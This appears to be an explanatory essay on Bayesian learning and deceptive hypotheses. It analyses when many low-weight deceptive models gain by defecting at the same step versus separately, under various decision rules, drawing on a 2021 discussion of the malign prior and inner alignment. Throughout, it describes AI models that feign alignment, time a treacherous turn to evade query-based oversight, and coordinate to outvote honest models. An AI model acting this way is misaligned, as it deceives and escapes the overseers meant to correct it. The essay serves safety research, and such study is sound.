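# Whether many low-weight deceptive hypotheses could defect at the same moment and outvote the honest one

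## Posterior weight, deceptive hypotheses and the moment of defection

A Bayesian learner makes predictions by dividing its belief among many candidate explanations of its data. Each candidate, called a hypothesis (or sometimes a "model" or "policy"), is a complete rule that gives probabilities for the next output or observation, given everything seen so far. As data arrive, the learner shifts belief towards the hypotheses that predicted them well, and it bases its own output on those it still believes to some degree.

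This works well against hypotheses that are merely wrong, because a wrong rule usually makes errors early and often. It works less well against a hypothesis that predicts correctly for a long time and then deliberately makes a false prediction when the error does damage. One such hypothesis with low posterior weight can do little harm, but many of them might together outweigh the correct hypothesis. If they all defected at the same step, they could determine what the learner does. They cannot communicate, so it is not obvious that they would find the same step or gain by doing so.

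### How evidence moves weight

A learner starts with a prior weight on every hypothesis, a positive number that measures its belief in that hypothesis before any data. The prior weights sum to 1. For example, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, take the hypotheses to be computer programs and make each weight proportional to $2^{-\text{length}}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. They add that the programs' relative lengths depend on the programming language, and that there is no clear standard for choosing one. The prior therefore depends partly on a choice made by whoever builds the learner.

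The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that it gave to the data that actually came, multiplied up step by step. Its posterior weight, the share of belief it holds after the evidence so far, is the prior weight times the likelihood, rescaled so that all the shares again sum to 1:

$$w(h \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{w(h)\prod_{k<t} h(x_k \mid x_{<k})}{\sum_{g} w(g)\prod_{k<t} g(x_k \mid x_{<k})}$$

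Here $x_{<t}$ is the record of everything before step $t$, $h(x_k \mid x_{<k})$ is the probability that hypothesis $h$ assigned to item $k$ given the earlier items, and the sum in the denominator runs over all hypotheses $g$.

Suppose a source emits 0s and 1s and the learner considers only two hypotheses. Hypothesis A assigns probability 0.9 to a 1 at every step, B assigns it 0.5, and their prior weights are 0.2 and 0.8. Three 1s arrive. The likelihoods are $0.9^3 = 0.729$ and $0.5^3 = 0.125$, and multiplying by the priors gives 0.1458 for A and 0.1 for B. Dividing each by their total, 0.2458, gives posterior weights of about 0.59 for A and 0.41 for B. Three observations were enough to overcome A's four-to-one disadvantage because the two hypotheses assigned different probabilities to each one.

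Disagreement is in fact the only thing that counts. Dividing the posterior weight of one hypothesis, $d$, by that of another, $h$, cancels the denominator:

$$\frac{w(d \mid x_{<t})}{w(h \mid x_{<t})} = \frac{w(d)}{w(h)}\prod_{k<t}\frac{d(x_k \mid x_{<k})}{h(x_k \mid x_{<k})}$$

At any step where the two gave the same probability to what happened, the factor is 1 and the ratio does not move.

### Hypotheses that match until they defect

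The honest hypothesis predicts the intended behaviour at every step. A deceptive hypothesis matches it until a moment the deceptive hypothesis selects, then defects by deliberately predicting something else. Other writers use "treacherous" or "malign", not always with the same meaning. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a research outline from May 2021, counts any hypothesis with catastrophic output as malign, and applies "treacherous turn" to harmful changes of behaviour after deployment, even without deception. The narrower definition is needed here because asking whether hypotheses could defect at the same moment only makes sense if they select their moment.

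A mathematical rule can act deliberately if it includes a computation that plans. For example, a program might simulate a mind, or a whole world of minds, and base its output on what they decide. *Deceptive Alignment*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, describes why a planner inside a trained model might behave well at first. The planner could have its own objective and learn that the training process will modify it if it scores poorly. In a Bayesian learner, the counterpart of modification is loss of weight. A planner without weight has no influence, and it keeps its weight by predicting correctly.

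The learner can do little about this in advance. As long as a deceptive hypothesis makes the same predictions as the honest one, every factor in the ratio formula is 1, so the ratio of their weights stays where the prior put it, however many observations the learner makes. For example, if the honest hypothesis starts with a prior weight of two in a million and 80 deceptive ones start with one in ten million each, the remaining 99.999% of belief sits on hypotheses that are wrong. Once the data have eliminated those, the honest hypothesis holds 20% and each deceptive one 1%. Each surviving weight has grown by a factor of 100,000, so the honest hypothesis is still twenty times as heavy as each deceptive one.

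Until it defects, a deceptive hypothesis makes the same predictions as the honest one. Data from that period reduce the weight of hypotheses that are wrong by accident, but they don't change the ratio between the deceptive and honest hypotheses' weights. The prior alone sets that ratio, and researchers disagree about which side it favours. A prior can be good for prediction without being safe. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* points out that Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, supports expecting the truth to be among the shortest hypotheses that fit the data, which is a weaker claim than expecting it to be the shortest. Errors too rare to hurt a predictor's average score can also be disastrous for someone acting on the predictions if an adversary chooses when they occur.

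### One checked error

A deterministic hypothesis gives probability 1 to a single output at each step and 0 to everything else. If it defects and the learner then sees the right answer, the factor for that step is 0. This makes the whole product 0, so the posterior weight also falls to 0 and stays there, however accurate the hypothesis is later. A deterministic deceptive hypothesis therefore has only one chance to defect, so the timing matters a great deal.

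The one-chance rule applies only when predictions are checked. Cohen and colleagues study a learner that imitates a person, the demonstrator, and sometimes lets that person choose the action. Their formula for updating a hypothesis's weight multiplies only over the steps at which the demonstrator chose, so a hypothesis loses no weight for a false prediction at a step where the learner acted alone.

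How much weight a deceptive hypothesis loses by defecting also depends on whether predictions are deterministic. Suppose a hypothesis with 1% of the weight gives the true output a probability of 0.1 where all the others give it 0.9. Its weight falls to about 0.11%, which is a heavy loss but not elimination. If it lowers the probability only from 0.9 to 0.85, its weight relative to the honest hypothesis drops by less than 6%, so it can do this many times without being eliminated. Cohen and colleagues remark that when the demonstrator is random, a learner can't simply discard a hypothesis after one wrong prediction. The possibility of small shifts in probability also came up in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post in which Michael Cohen announced the paper in February 2021. Much of the argument there still treats a single error as eliminating a hypothesis,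 and one participant explicitly assumed that every deceptive model errs once.

### Eighty light hypotheses and one honest one

In this example, a learner chooses between two possible outputs at every step and then sees the right answer. One honest hypothesis holds 20% of the weight, and eighty deceptive hypotheses hold 1% each, so the combined deceptive weight $W$ is 80%. All the hypotheses are deterministic, and the learner produces whichever output has more total weight behind it. Other decision rules, such as sampling a hypothesis at random, give different results.

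If only one of the eighty deceptive hypotheses defects, the right output has 99% of the weight and the wrong one 1%, so the learner answers correctly. The defector's weight then falls to zero, and the other hypotheses absorb it in proportion to their own weights, which raises the honest hypothesis from 20% to 20/99, or about 20.2%.

If all eighty deceptive hypotheses defect at the same step, the wrong output has 80% of the weight and the learner produces it. When the right answer then appears, all eighty fall to zero and the honest hypothesis has all the weight from that step on. The defection therefore produces exactly one wrong output, which loses the learner a point if it is guessing coin flips but may be enough for the deception to succeed if the output is an action that nobody can undo.

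The example favors the deceptive hypotheses by allowing only two outputs, so any that defect at the same step must make the same false prediction. With a thousand outputs, they would also have to converge on the same false one. This is a considerable extra requirement because, as a participant in the 2021 discussion observed, two deceptive models with different goals need different false predictions to achieve them.

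The example also favors the learner by including an honest hypothesis. Realizability is the assumption that the true source of the data is among the hypotheses, with positive prior weight. Cohen and colleagues rely on it: they allow the environment and the demonstrator to behave in almost any way, and assume only that the demonstrator's policy belongs to some known countable class. The prior weight can be very small. One participant in the discussion imagined models a trillion bits long, and under the length-based prior a program of that size starts with a weight of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. The data still cannot eliminate the true source, because it never gives probability zero to something that it then produces (setting aside events of probability zero). It therefore remains after every defector has gone. Without realizability, every hypothesis might be wrong somewhere, and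 the learner might have no correct hypothesis left.

### Where the question arose

The worry about scheming hypotheses grew out of work on the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, which covers every computer program that outputs strings and gives shorter ones more weight. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that this prior may be "malign", and Mark Xu explained the argument in detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

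Xu's example is a learner that predicts what a person will type next. One program that does this simulates the person and the room. Others simulate the Earth, or the universe from its beginning, and another simulates a different universe whose inhabitants are themselves simulating ours. The universal prior penalises length and ignores running time, so an enormous simulation isn't penalised if its program is short. If the other universe has simple enough laws, the program that simulates it could be the shortest. If its inhabitants worked out that someone was relying on the universal prior for an important decision, they would have a reason to predict accurately up to that decision and then change the output to suit their preferences. On Xu's account, nobody needs to write this deception into the program, because the inhabitants arrive at it by reasoning.

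Xu also considered the objection that many such groups would have opposed preferences and cancel each other out. He replied that one simple universe might dominate any given decision, and that the groups could coordinate. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) reports that the argument as a whole never made sense to its author. A review posted under Xu's piece, by contrast, treated the universal prior as incidental. The reviewer expected the same trouble with any powerful predictor that favours simple explanations, frames its hypotheses directly in terms of its own inputs and outputs, and can reason about which civilisations would simulate it.

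*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* applied the question to a concrete learner. Inner alignment is the problem of keeping a training process from selecting a model that pursues aims of its own. Cohen proposed, in outline, that the learner ask a person for help whenever plausible hypotheses disagree. The first objection in the discussion was a case of joint defection with $N$ hypotheses, one of them correct, and $N$ decisions. At one decision, which the learner cannot identify beforehand, all the bad hypotheses make the same catastrophic prediction. At each of the others, a single bad hypothesis rejects the right answer. Every decision looks the same to the learner, with one hypothesis against all the rest, so it has to ask for help every time.

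Cohen argued that deceptive hypotheses would have no motive to spread their errors out so inconveniently. Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Deceptive Alignment*, objected that this seemed to require deceptive models to be bad at coordinating, and asked why anyone should expect that. The exchange that followed distinguished two opposite kinds of coordination. In one, deceptive hypotheses take turns, which wears out the person who answers the learner's questions. In the other, they copy the true model perfectly, wait until the learner no longer consults it, and then defect simultaneously, which would allow, in the words of the comment that proposed the scenario, "arbitrarily bad worst-case behavior".

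Work on monitoring trained models raises the same concern. *Monitoring for deceptive alignment* suggests that a staged opportunity to misbehave might catch some deceptive models, including those unwilling to wait and defect with the others.

In these arguments, the Bayesian learner represents a training process, which selects among models as data come in, rather than the resulting model. People disagree about how well it describes the training of neural networks. One participant in the 2021 discussion thought most of the danger came from the ways gradient descent, the usual training method, departs from Bayesian updating, while another expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian updating.

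## What changes when light hypotheses defect together

In the example, the eighty deceptive hypotheses caused one wrong output by defecting at the same step. Suppose instead that they defect at eighty different steps, with the same starting weights and the same total number of false predictions. Bunching means defecting at the same step, and spreading out means defecting at different steps. Which does more damage depends on the learner's decision rule, the way it turns weighted hypotheses into one output.

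The calculations for the example are new and don't come from a published source. Like the example, they assume that the hypotheses are deterministic, that there are two possible outputs, and that the right answer appears after every step, whatever the learner produced.

### Voting by weight

The example so far used weighted majority, the rule by which the output with more total weight wins. If the eighty defect one at a time, the honest hypothesis and all those that have yet to defect outvote each defector. Only the honest hypothesis opposes the last defector, but it is still twenty times as heavy. Even that last wrong output therefore has less than 5% of the weight, and the learner makes no errors. If all eighty defect together, the learner is certain to make one error, as before.

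From the starting weights, 51 of the eighty deceptive hypotheses are enough to win a vote if they defect together. If 59 have already defected one at a time, the remaining 21 can still outvote the honest hypothesis by 21 to 20. The deceptive hypotheses do best against a vote by forming two groups, which produces two wrong outputs instead of one. The first 55 defect and win by 55 to 45, and the other 25 defect later and win by 25 to 20.

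Hutter (2009) points out in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* that each error under weighted majority eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, while the true hypothesis always survives. If the true hypothesis starts with weight $w$, the learner can therefore make at most $\log_2(1/w)$ errors. For a weight of 20%, this limit is about 2.3, so the deceptive hypotheses can't outvote the true one a third time.

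Deceptive hypotheses can outvote the honest one only if their combined weight $W$ exceeds its weight. If the honest hypothesis held 51%, no timing could produce a wrong output, however many deceptive hypotheses shared the other 49%. The weight of each one matters very little, since a thousand hypotheses that defect together count as much as one hypothesis with their total weight.

The limit on errors also depends on how soon the learner sees the right answers. If it saw them only after every tenth step, a group that defected right after one of these checks could control the next ten outputs before losing any weight.

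### Sampling a new hypothesis at every step

A learner can also pick one hypothesis at random at each step, with probabilities equal to the current posterior weights, and output its prediction. If the eighty defect at the same step, the learner has an 80% chance of picking a defector and making one error, and a 20% chance of making none.

If they spread out, the chance of an error at the first defection is only 1/100. One hypothesis then disappears, so the chance at the second defection is 1/99, and so on up to 1/21 at the last. To get through all eighty steps without an error, the learner has to avoid the defector every time:

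$$\frac{99}{100}\times\frac{98}{99}\times\frac{97}{98}\times\dots\times\frac{20}{21}=\frac{20}{100}=0.2$$

Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves the honest hypothesis's starting weight. The chance of at least one wrong output is again 80%.

The same cancellation happens however the deceptive hypotheses are grouped. At each step, the chance of a right output is the weight that survives the step divided by the weight that entered it, so the product over all steps is always 0.2. With two groups of forty, for example, it is 60/100 times 20/60. Under this rule, if each deceptive hypothesis defects once, coordinating doesn't change the chance that at least one defection succeeds.

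They can change how many succeed. The expected number of wrong outputs is the sum of the chances at the separate steps. For a bunched defection this is 0.8, and for eighty separate ones it is

$$\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{99}+\frac{1}{98}+\dots+\frac{1}{21}\approx 1.59$$

When the eighty deceptive hypotheses defect at different times, the learner makes exactly one error about 33% of the time and two or more about 47% of the time. Its expected number of errors is close to the upper limit Hutter gives for a randomising Bayesian learner, which is $\ln(1/w)$, or about 1.61 here, where $w$ is the honest hypothesis's prior weight.

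Spreading out the defections produces more errors because the learner gets rid of the deceptive hypotheses more slowly. A bunched defection raises the honest hypothesis from 20% of the weight to 100% in one step, whereas after forty separate defections it holds only a third, and after sixty it holds half. Cohen and colleagues describe the same contrast when they consider training their imitator on a run of demonstrated actions before it acts alone. The true model's posterior weight rises very slightly each time if many models of similar weight disagree with it at different steps, but nearly doubles if half of the models disagree at once.

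The difference between 0.8 and 1.59 matters for some kinds of harm and not others. If a single wrong output does irreversible harm, the relevant figure is the 80% chance of at least one, which is the same for both timings. If each wrong output does a separate, limited amount of damage, spreading the defections out does about twice as much damage.

### The same contrast in ensembles of classifiers

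Ensemble learning, which combines many classifiers by a vote, has a version of this problem without deception. Researchers compare the vote with a Gibbs classifier, which picks one voter at random for each example, with probability proportional to its weight. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) repeats a well-known result that the vote's error rate is at most twice the Gibbs error rate. With two possible outputs, this holds because whenever the vote is wrong, voters with at least half the weight are wrong, so a randomly picked voter has at least an even chance of being wrong.

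The running example shows that this limit can be the same whether the defections are spread out or simultaneous. If the weights stay fixed, as they do once an ensemble is in use, and the defections are spread over eighty steps, a random voter is wrong 1% of the time at each of those steps. If all the defections fall on one of those steps instead, a random voter is wrong 80% of the time at that step and never at the other 79, so the average over the eighty steps is still 1%. The limit on the vote's error rate is therefore 2% in both cases, but the vote makes no errors in the first case and one in the second, an error rate of 1.25%.

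The missing information is the correlation between the voters' errors. *On PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Random Forests* (2018) explains that errors tend to cancel out in a vote when correlations are low, even if the individual classifiers are weak. It also gives a formula for the Gibbs error rate, $e + d/2$, where $e$ is the chance that two independently picked voters are both wrong and $d$ is the chance that they disagree. With the defections spread out, $e$ is 0.01% and $d$ is 1.98%. With the defections bunched, $e$ is 0.8% and $d$ is 0.4%. The Gibbs error rate is 1% in both cases, but a joint error is eighty times as likely when the defections are bunched.

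*On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) still faults the factor-two bound for ignoring diversity and error correlations among voters. Other bounds account for joint errors and disagreement, but they describe voters whose errors follow a stable pattern over the data. A deceptive hypothesis can choose when to err, so low correlation in the past is weak evidence that such hypotheses won't err together at a critical step.

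If the weights stayed fixed, a learner that samples at every step would make 0.8 errors on average under either timing. The increase to 1.59 comes entirely from updating, because each elimination shifts some of the lost weight to deceptive hypotheses that have not yet defected.

### Keeping one hypothesis

Suppose the learner draws a hypothesis once, before any defection, and follows it from then on. With probability 0.2 it draws the honest one and makes no errors. With probability 0.8 it draws a deceptive one and makes exactly one error, at the step where that hypothesis defects. The chance of an error and the expected number of errors are therefore both 0.8, regardless of when the other 79 deceptive hypotheses defect.

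This assumes that the learner keeps its hypothesis even after seeing it fail. A more sensible learner would draw again from the hypotheses that have not failed. At any step, its current hypothesis would then have the same probabilities as a new draw from the posterior, so it would have the same 80% chance of at least one error as a learner that samples every time, and the same 1.59 expected errors if the defections spread out. Replacing a failed hypothesis therefore exposes the learner to further deceptive ones, but keeping it would be reasonable only if it were sure to defect just once.

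### Following the heaviest hypothesis

A learner that always follows the single heaviest hypothesis is safe in the original example, because the honest hypothesis has 20% of the weight and no deceptive one can overtake it from 1%. Defecting together doesn't help the deceptive hypotheses, since this rule never adds their weights. Suppose instead that the honest hypothesis had 1% and 990 deceptive ones had 0.1% each. If they all defected at once, they would outvote the honest hypothesis 99% to 1% under weighted majority, but the heaviest-hypothesis rule would still make no error.

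This protection disappears if each deceptive hypothesis is slightly heavier than the honest one. For example, the honest hypothesis could have 1.2% of the weight and the eighty deceptive ones about 1.235% each, with tiny differences so that there is always a clear leader. If all eighty defect together, the learner follows the leader and makes one error, after which only the honest hypothesis is left. If they defect one at a time, from heaviest to lightest, each is the leader when it defects, so the learner makes eighty errors.

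Hutter shows that if the true hypothesis ranks $m$-th by weight, a learner that always follows the top surviving hypothesis makes at most $m-1$ errors. Here the honest hypothesis ranks 81st, so the learner makes at most 80. This limit depends on the number of heavier hypotheses, not on their combined weight.

To cause all eighty errors, the deceptive hypotheses must defect at separate steps, from heaviest to lightest. A hypothesis that defects before it leads is eliminated without affecting the output. If the eighty defected from lightest to heaviest, only the last defection would cause an error. In a random order, the expected number of errors is $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/80$, or about five, which is far fewer than eighty but still more than if they all defected at once.

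Under a variant of the rule, the hypotheses need not defect in any particular order. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) considers $N$ equally heavy deterministic hypotheses, one of them true, where each of the others first departs from the truth at a different step. The predictor scores each possible next symbol by the weight of the heaviest hypothesis that predicts it. A single defector weighs as much as any hypothesis on the other side, so the predictor gives both symbols a probability of one half at each of the $N-1$ steps. With 81 hypotheses, a learner that picks its output at those odds makes forty expected errors over the eighty steps.

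A weighted majority vote handles the changed weights much better. The same eighty hypotheses could cause at most six errors, by defecting in groups of 41, 20, 10, 5, 3 and 1. The last can succeed alone because it outweighs the honest hypothesis, so the hypotheses would now cause one error even if each defected separately. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* offers the intuition that an error by a Bayesian learner eliminates half of the candidates, while an error by a learner that follows the heaviest candidate may eliminate only that one.

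### When the learner can ask for help

Some decision rules allow a query, in which the learner hands the decision to a trusted person and learns from the answer. A consensus rule, such as the one Cohen and colleagues propose, acts only as far as all the leading hypotheses agree. If the learner consults all 81 hypotheses in the original example, any defection causes disagreement and a query, so neither timing produces a wrong output. The learner makes 80 queries if 80 hypotheses defect at separate times, but only one if they defect together.

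Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, sketched a compromise between voting and querying in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Her learner produces an output if all surviving hypotheses support it, or if the hypotheses supporting it outweigh those supporting the other output by more than an assumed upper limit on the combined deceptive weight. Otherwise it makes a query. This margin prevents the deceptive hypotheses from deciding the vote. The learner also starts by discarding any hypothesis lighter than a known lower limit on the honest one's weight.

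With a margin of 80% and a lower limit of 1%, the learner in the running example discards none of the eighty deceptive hypotheses. It compares the surviving hypotheses' starting weights without rescaling them. If all eighty defect together, the wrong output leads by only 60 points, so the learner makes a query. If they defect separately, the right output leads by 98 points at the first defection, 97 at the second, and 81 at the eighteenth, so the learner acts correctly without help. At the nineteenth, the lead is exactly 80 points, which is not enough, so that defection and every later one cause a query, for a total of 62. The margin therefore prevents the error that an ordinary vote would make, but the learner has to make a query for most of the defections when they happen separately.

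### Which timing does more damage

The table gives the results for eighty defections. It uses the original weights except where it says otherwise.

| Decision rule | Eighty separate steps | One shared step | More costly timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted majority | No wrong output | One wrong output, with certainty | Bunching |
| New sample at every step | 80% chance of at least one wrong output; 1.59 expected | 80% chance of one; 0.8 expected | Equal chance of any error, but more errors when spread out |
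| One hypothesis drawn and kept | 80% chance of one wrong output | 80% chance of one wrong output | Neither |
| Heaviest hypothesis, honest one leading | No wrong output | No wrong output | Neither |
| Heaviest hypothesis, each deceptive one slightly heavier | Up to 80 wrong outputs, depending on the order | One wrong output | Spreading out |
| Consensus of all 81 | 80 queries | One query | Spreading out |
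| Vote with an 80% margin | 62 queries | One query | Spreading out |

Light deceptive hypotheses must defect together to win a vote, but doing so lets a learner that consults every hypothesis eliminate all eighty with one query. A deceptive hypothesis would therefore need to know the learner's decision rule before it could tell which timing works better.

Some common training methods resemble the heaviest-hypothesis rule more than a vote. Poland and Hutter observe that fitting a neural network with suitable regularisation, a penalty on complexity, amounts to searching for the heaviest hypothesis in a class, or at least approximating it. They note that only the resulting model makes predictions, and that some forms of regularisation don't fit this description. In the 2021 discussion, Paul Christiano drew the same comparison and expected efficient algorithms to run a single hypothesis most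 of the time.

If that is right, many light hypotheses defecting together are mainly a danger to learners that combine predictions. A training process that ends with one fixed model is closer to choosing a single hypothesis and keeping it, except that the choice depends on weight instead of chance. Once training is over, the rejected hypotheses can't affect the output by defecting, together or separately. The remaining risk is that the selected model is deceptive, since it could then defect without the others.

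## How much weight deceptive hypotheses could hold together

The running example assumes that the deceptive hypotheses together hold 80% of the weight and the honest one holds 20%. In a real learner, the prior and the data would determine these shares. The prior could favour deceptive hypotheses enormously. Data from the waiting period can also favour them if every honest hypothesis is slightly wrong, but can't favour them over an honest hypothesis that is exactly right.

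### A ratio that depends on program length

In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano guessed that the correct model of a person would have a prior weight below $2^{-10^{14}}$. Cohen thought this number would soon stop mattering, because most wrong hypotheses fail early. He estimated that at least half of the models heavier than the truth would fail to predict the paragraph he was writing, if that were the learner's first observation. Once such errors have eliminated everything else, only honest and deceptive hypotheses remain, and their shares depend on one ratio:

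$$r=\frac{W}{w_{\text{honest}}},\qquad w_{\text{honest}}=\frac{1}{1+r}$$

In the running example, $r$ is 4. The simplicity prior makes weight proportional to $2^{-\text{length}}$, so a program $k$ bits shorter than another has $2^k$ times its weight. A single deceptive program only two bits shorter than the honest one would therefore hold 80% of the weight. If it were ten bits shorter, it would hold 99.9%, and if it were ten bits longer, 0.1%.

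Nobody can estimate program lengths that precisely. For models a trillion bits long, Christiano said it wouldn't surprise him if the honest one needed 100 extra bits, a difference of 0.00000001%. He didn't know whether the gap would be that small or closer to 0.01%, which would be 100 million bits. Kosoy's algorithm makes more queries as this ratio grows, and Christiano replied that he put "significant probability" on a ratio of $2^{100}$ or more. At $2^{100}$, the honest hypothesis would have less than one part in $10^{30}$ of the weight.

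### Many programs from one

Deceptive hypotheses could far outweigh the truth even if there are few of them. Cohen pointed out that a single deceptive model with $n$ times the weight of the truth can defect only once, so the learner needs one query to stop it rather than $n$. Christiano replied that if a deceptive program is shorter than the true one, there will also be many deceptive programs, because a program can be lengthened without changing what it does.

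Suppose the shortest deceptive program is 100 bits shorter than the honest one. Adding one meaningless bit gives two new programs, since the bit can be 0 or 1. Adding two gives four, and so on. With up to 99 bits of padding, the total is

$$1+2+4+\dots+2^{99}=2^{100}-1$$

and every one of these programs is still shorter than the honest one.

Padding creates many programs but little extra weight. Ten bits of padding give 1,024 versions, each 1/1,024 as heavy as the original, so together they weigh the same as the original. (A programming language also has to use bits to mark where the padding ends, or the weights over all lengths of padding would add up to infinity.) The honest program has padded versions too, so the ratio stays near $2^{100}$, the value set by the difference in length. The padding argument therefore explains how a heavy deceptive hypothesis could become many light ones, but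 not why the deceptive program would be shorter.

If the extra bits do nothing, all the padded versions make identical predictions and defect at the same step, so the learner can treat them as one hypothesis. A single checked error then eliminates them all. Christiano added that the bits could be useful instead. For example, ten bits could select one of 1,024 moments for the defection, or change the planner's goal. The padded versions would then be separate hypotheses, and eliminating one would leave the others.

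### Whether the honest program must be simpler

Cohen's best guess was that the honest model needs fewer bits than a deceptive one. A deceptive model has to compute the truth to match it, and also has to decide when and how to defect. The part that computes the truth would be an honest model on its own, and Cohen thought this part must be simpler than the whole.

Christiano answered that a subroutine can be longer than the program that contains it, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. If the truth is a detailed simulation of a person, and a shorter program can generate that simulation, then the simulation is a subroutine of a simpler program.

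*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* shows how this can happen with an invented programming language. The language is ordinary Python, except that the programmer must type every letter and digit outside quotation marks ten times. A program with 1,000 such characters would therefore take 10,000 to write. But Python's `exec` instruction runs quoted text as code, and quoted text needs no repetition. Writing `exec` takes 40 letters, so the whole program needs only 1,040 characters. The quoted code is a subroutine of this program, but written as a separate program it would be almost ten times as long as the program that contains it.

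To defend the subroutine argument, Cohen would have to show that an honest program could use any reasoning that a deceptive planner uses to compress its model of the person, without added complexity. Christiano considered this the central difficulty. If it could be done, he said, the simplest model would already be safe and inner alignment would need no further solution. Cohen agreed and said this was his main view, but that he worked on inner alignment in case it was wrong.

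The subroutine argument is convincing when the deception is a separate piece of code. If a program computes the honest prediction and then checks the date to decide whether to defect, deleting the check leaves a shorter, honest program. The argument is much weaker against a planner that works out the honest prediction because predicting well serves its goals. Removing the goals might leave nothing to direct the reasoning, and a replacement would add bits. Christiano made a related point when he said that nearly equal lengths would be surprising without a very strong separation between a model's skills and its values.

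He thought Cohen's view was clearly wrong in the limit, where a short program could describe a simple universe in which planners eventually appear and take control. He thought it was probably wrong for smaller models too, but wanted someone to study that case more carefully. Cohen replied that running such a universe might still involve meaningful overhead. Neither of them offered a calculation, so it remains unclear whether the deceptive or the honest hypothesis is shorter.

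### Why waiting doesn't add weight

Hubinger had suggested that deceptive models could push the true model out of the group that the learner consults. Cohen didn't see how they could, because the inverse of the true model's posterior weight doesn't rise in expectation.

The proof takes two lines. Let $w_t$ be the posterior weight of the true hypothesis before step $t$, let $\mu(x)$ be the probability it gives to output $x$, and let $\xi(x)$ be the average probability that all the hypotheses give to $x$, weighted by their posterior weights. If $x$ appears, Bayesian updating gives

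$$\frac{1}{w_{t+1}}=\frac{1}{w_t}\cdot\frac{\xi(x)}{\mu(x)}$$

Under realizability, the outputs really do appear with the probabilities $\mu(x)$. The expected value of the new inverse is therefore

$$\sum_x \mu(x)\,\frac{1}{w_t}\cdot\frac{\xi(x)}{\mu(x)}=\frac{1}{w_t}\sum_x \xi(x)\le\frac{1}{w_t}$$

where the sums run over the outputs that $\mu$ considers possible. A quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value is a supermartingale.

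In the earlier example with a source of 0s and 1s, hypothesis A starts with a weight of 0.2, so its inverse weight is 5. A gives a 1 probability 0.9, while B gives it 0.5. If A is true, a 1 arrives with probability 0.9 and lowers A's inverse weight to about 3.22, while a 0 arrives with probability 0.1 and raises it to 21. The average is still $0.9\times3.22+0.1\times21 \approx 5$. The true hypothesis can lose weight through bad luck, and here a single 0 would reduce it from 20% to less than 5%, but such losses have to be rare enough to keep the average inverse weight the same.

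A positive supermartingale has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching ten times its starting value. The inverse of the true hypothesis's posterior weight is such a supermartingale, so the true hypothesis has at most a 10% chance of ever falling to a tenth of its prior weight. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proves more generally that, for any $\delta$, the posterior weight of the true hypothesis never falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight, with probability at least $1-\delta$. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) uses a supermartingale to prove that this weight stays above some positive constant with probability 1, but does not give the size of the constant.

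The 10% limit covers all steps together, so it doesn't grow if the deceptive hypotheses wait longer. If the true hypothesis is deterministic, as in the running example, its weight can never fall, because it gives probability 1 to every output that appears and no other hypothesis can do better.

The same calculation works for the ratio $r$. If the honest hypothesis is true, the expected value of $r$ never rises, and the chance that $r$ ever reaches ten times its starting value is at most 10%. While the deceptive hypotheses match the honest one's predictions exactly, $r$ doesn't change, even though both sides gain weight as other hypotheses fail.

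Hubinger then explained that he was assuming deceptive models with more prior weight than the true one. His scenario therefore depends on that advantage, and deceptive models without it cannot make up for it by waiting longer to defect.

Another exchange in the same discussion describes how a deceptive model could have such an advantage while starting with little information. It could be a short program that contains a better prior than the learner's own and uses it to infer the true model quickly. Suppose the true model is 10,000 bits long and the deceptive one 2,000. The deceptive model then starts out $2^{8000}$ times as heavy. It predicts worse than the true model while it is still learning about the person, which might reduce its relative weight by a factor of $2^{5000}$. The ratio would fall, as expected from the theorem, but the deceptive model would still be $2^{3000}$ times as heavy.

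### When no honest hypothesis is exactly right

The supermartingale result assumes that the true source is among the hypotheses. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, described in a reply to Cohen what might happen if it isn't. In his example, a learner tries to imitate a person called Sally, who has many small peculiarities, such as opinions about flowers, butter and salt. None can be inferred from the others, and no hypothesis gets them all right from the beginning. After a while, the leading hypotheses all predict Sally well in ordinary situations, but each has made a lucky guess about a different peculiarity.

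An honest hypothesis might be right about flowers while a deceptive one is right about butter. If butter unexpectedly becomes very important in Sally's life, the honest hypothesis will lose a lot of weight before its predictions about butter improve, even if they improve quickly. If this removes the last honest hypothesis from the leading group, only deceptive ones remain, and they could defect together.

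In an invented example, Ted starts with 20% of the weight, and Jerry is one of eighty deceptive hypotheses with 1% each. On each of six days, Sally does something with butter that Jerry gave probability 0.9 and all the others gave 0.5. Each day multiplies Jerry's weight relative to Ted's by 1.8, or by about 34 over the six days. Before any defection, Jerry's better predictions have raised his weight to about 26%, reduced Ted's to 15%, and increased the combined deceptive weight from 80% to 85%.

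Under realizability, a true hypothesis would also have been right about butter, so Jerry couldn't have expected to gain on it. Cohen argued that the realistic hypotheses will still include a best honest one, and that his reasoning could apply to it. Demski replied that there may be no single best one, because different hypotheses can keep overtaking each other forever as different facts about Sally become relevant.

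The example doesn't favour deception as such, since Ted would have gained if flowers had become important instead. But an honest hypothesis has to stay among the leaders the whole time, and the deceptive ones need only one period in which it doesn't. They also have more chances of a lucky guess if there are eighty of them and only one honest hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues accept that realizability is infeasible in many real settings, because a computational model will never match a person exactly. They think it plausible that a close enough approximation would also keep bad events unlikely, but they don't prove it.

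### Whether the universal prior favours simulators

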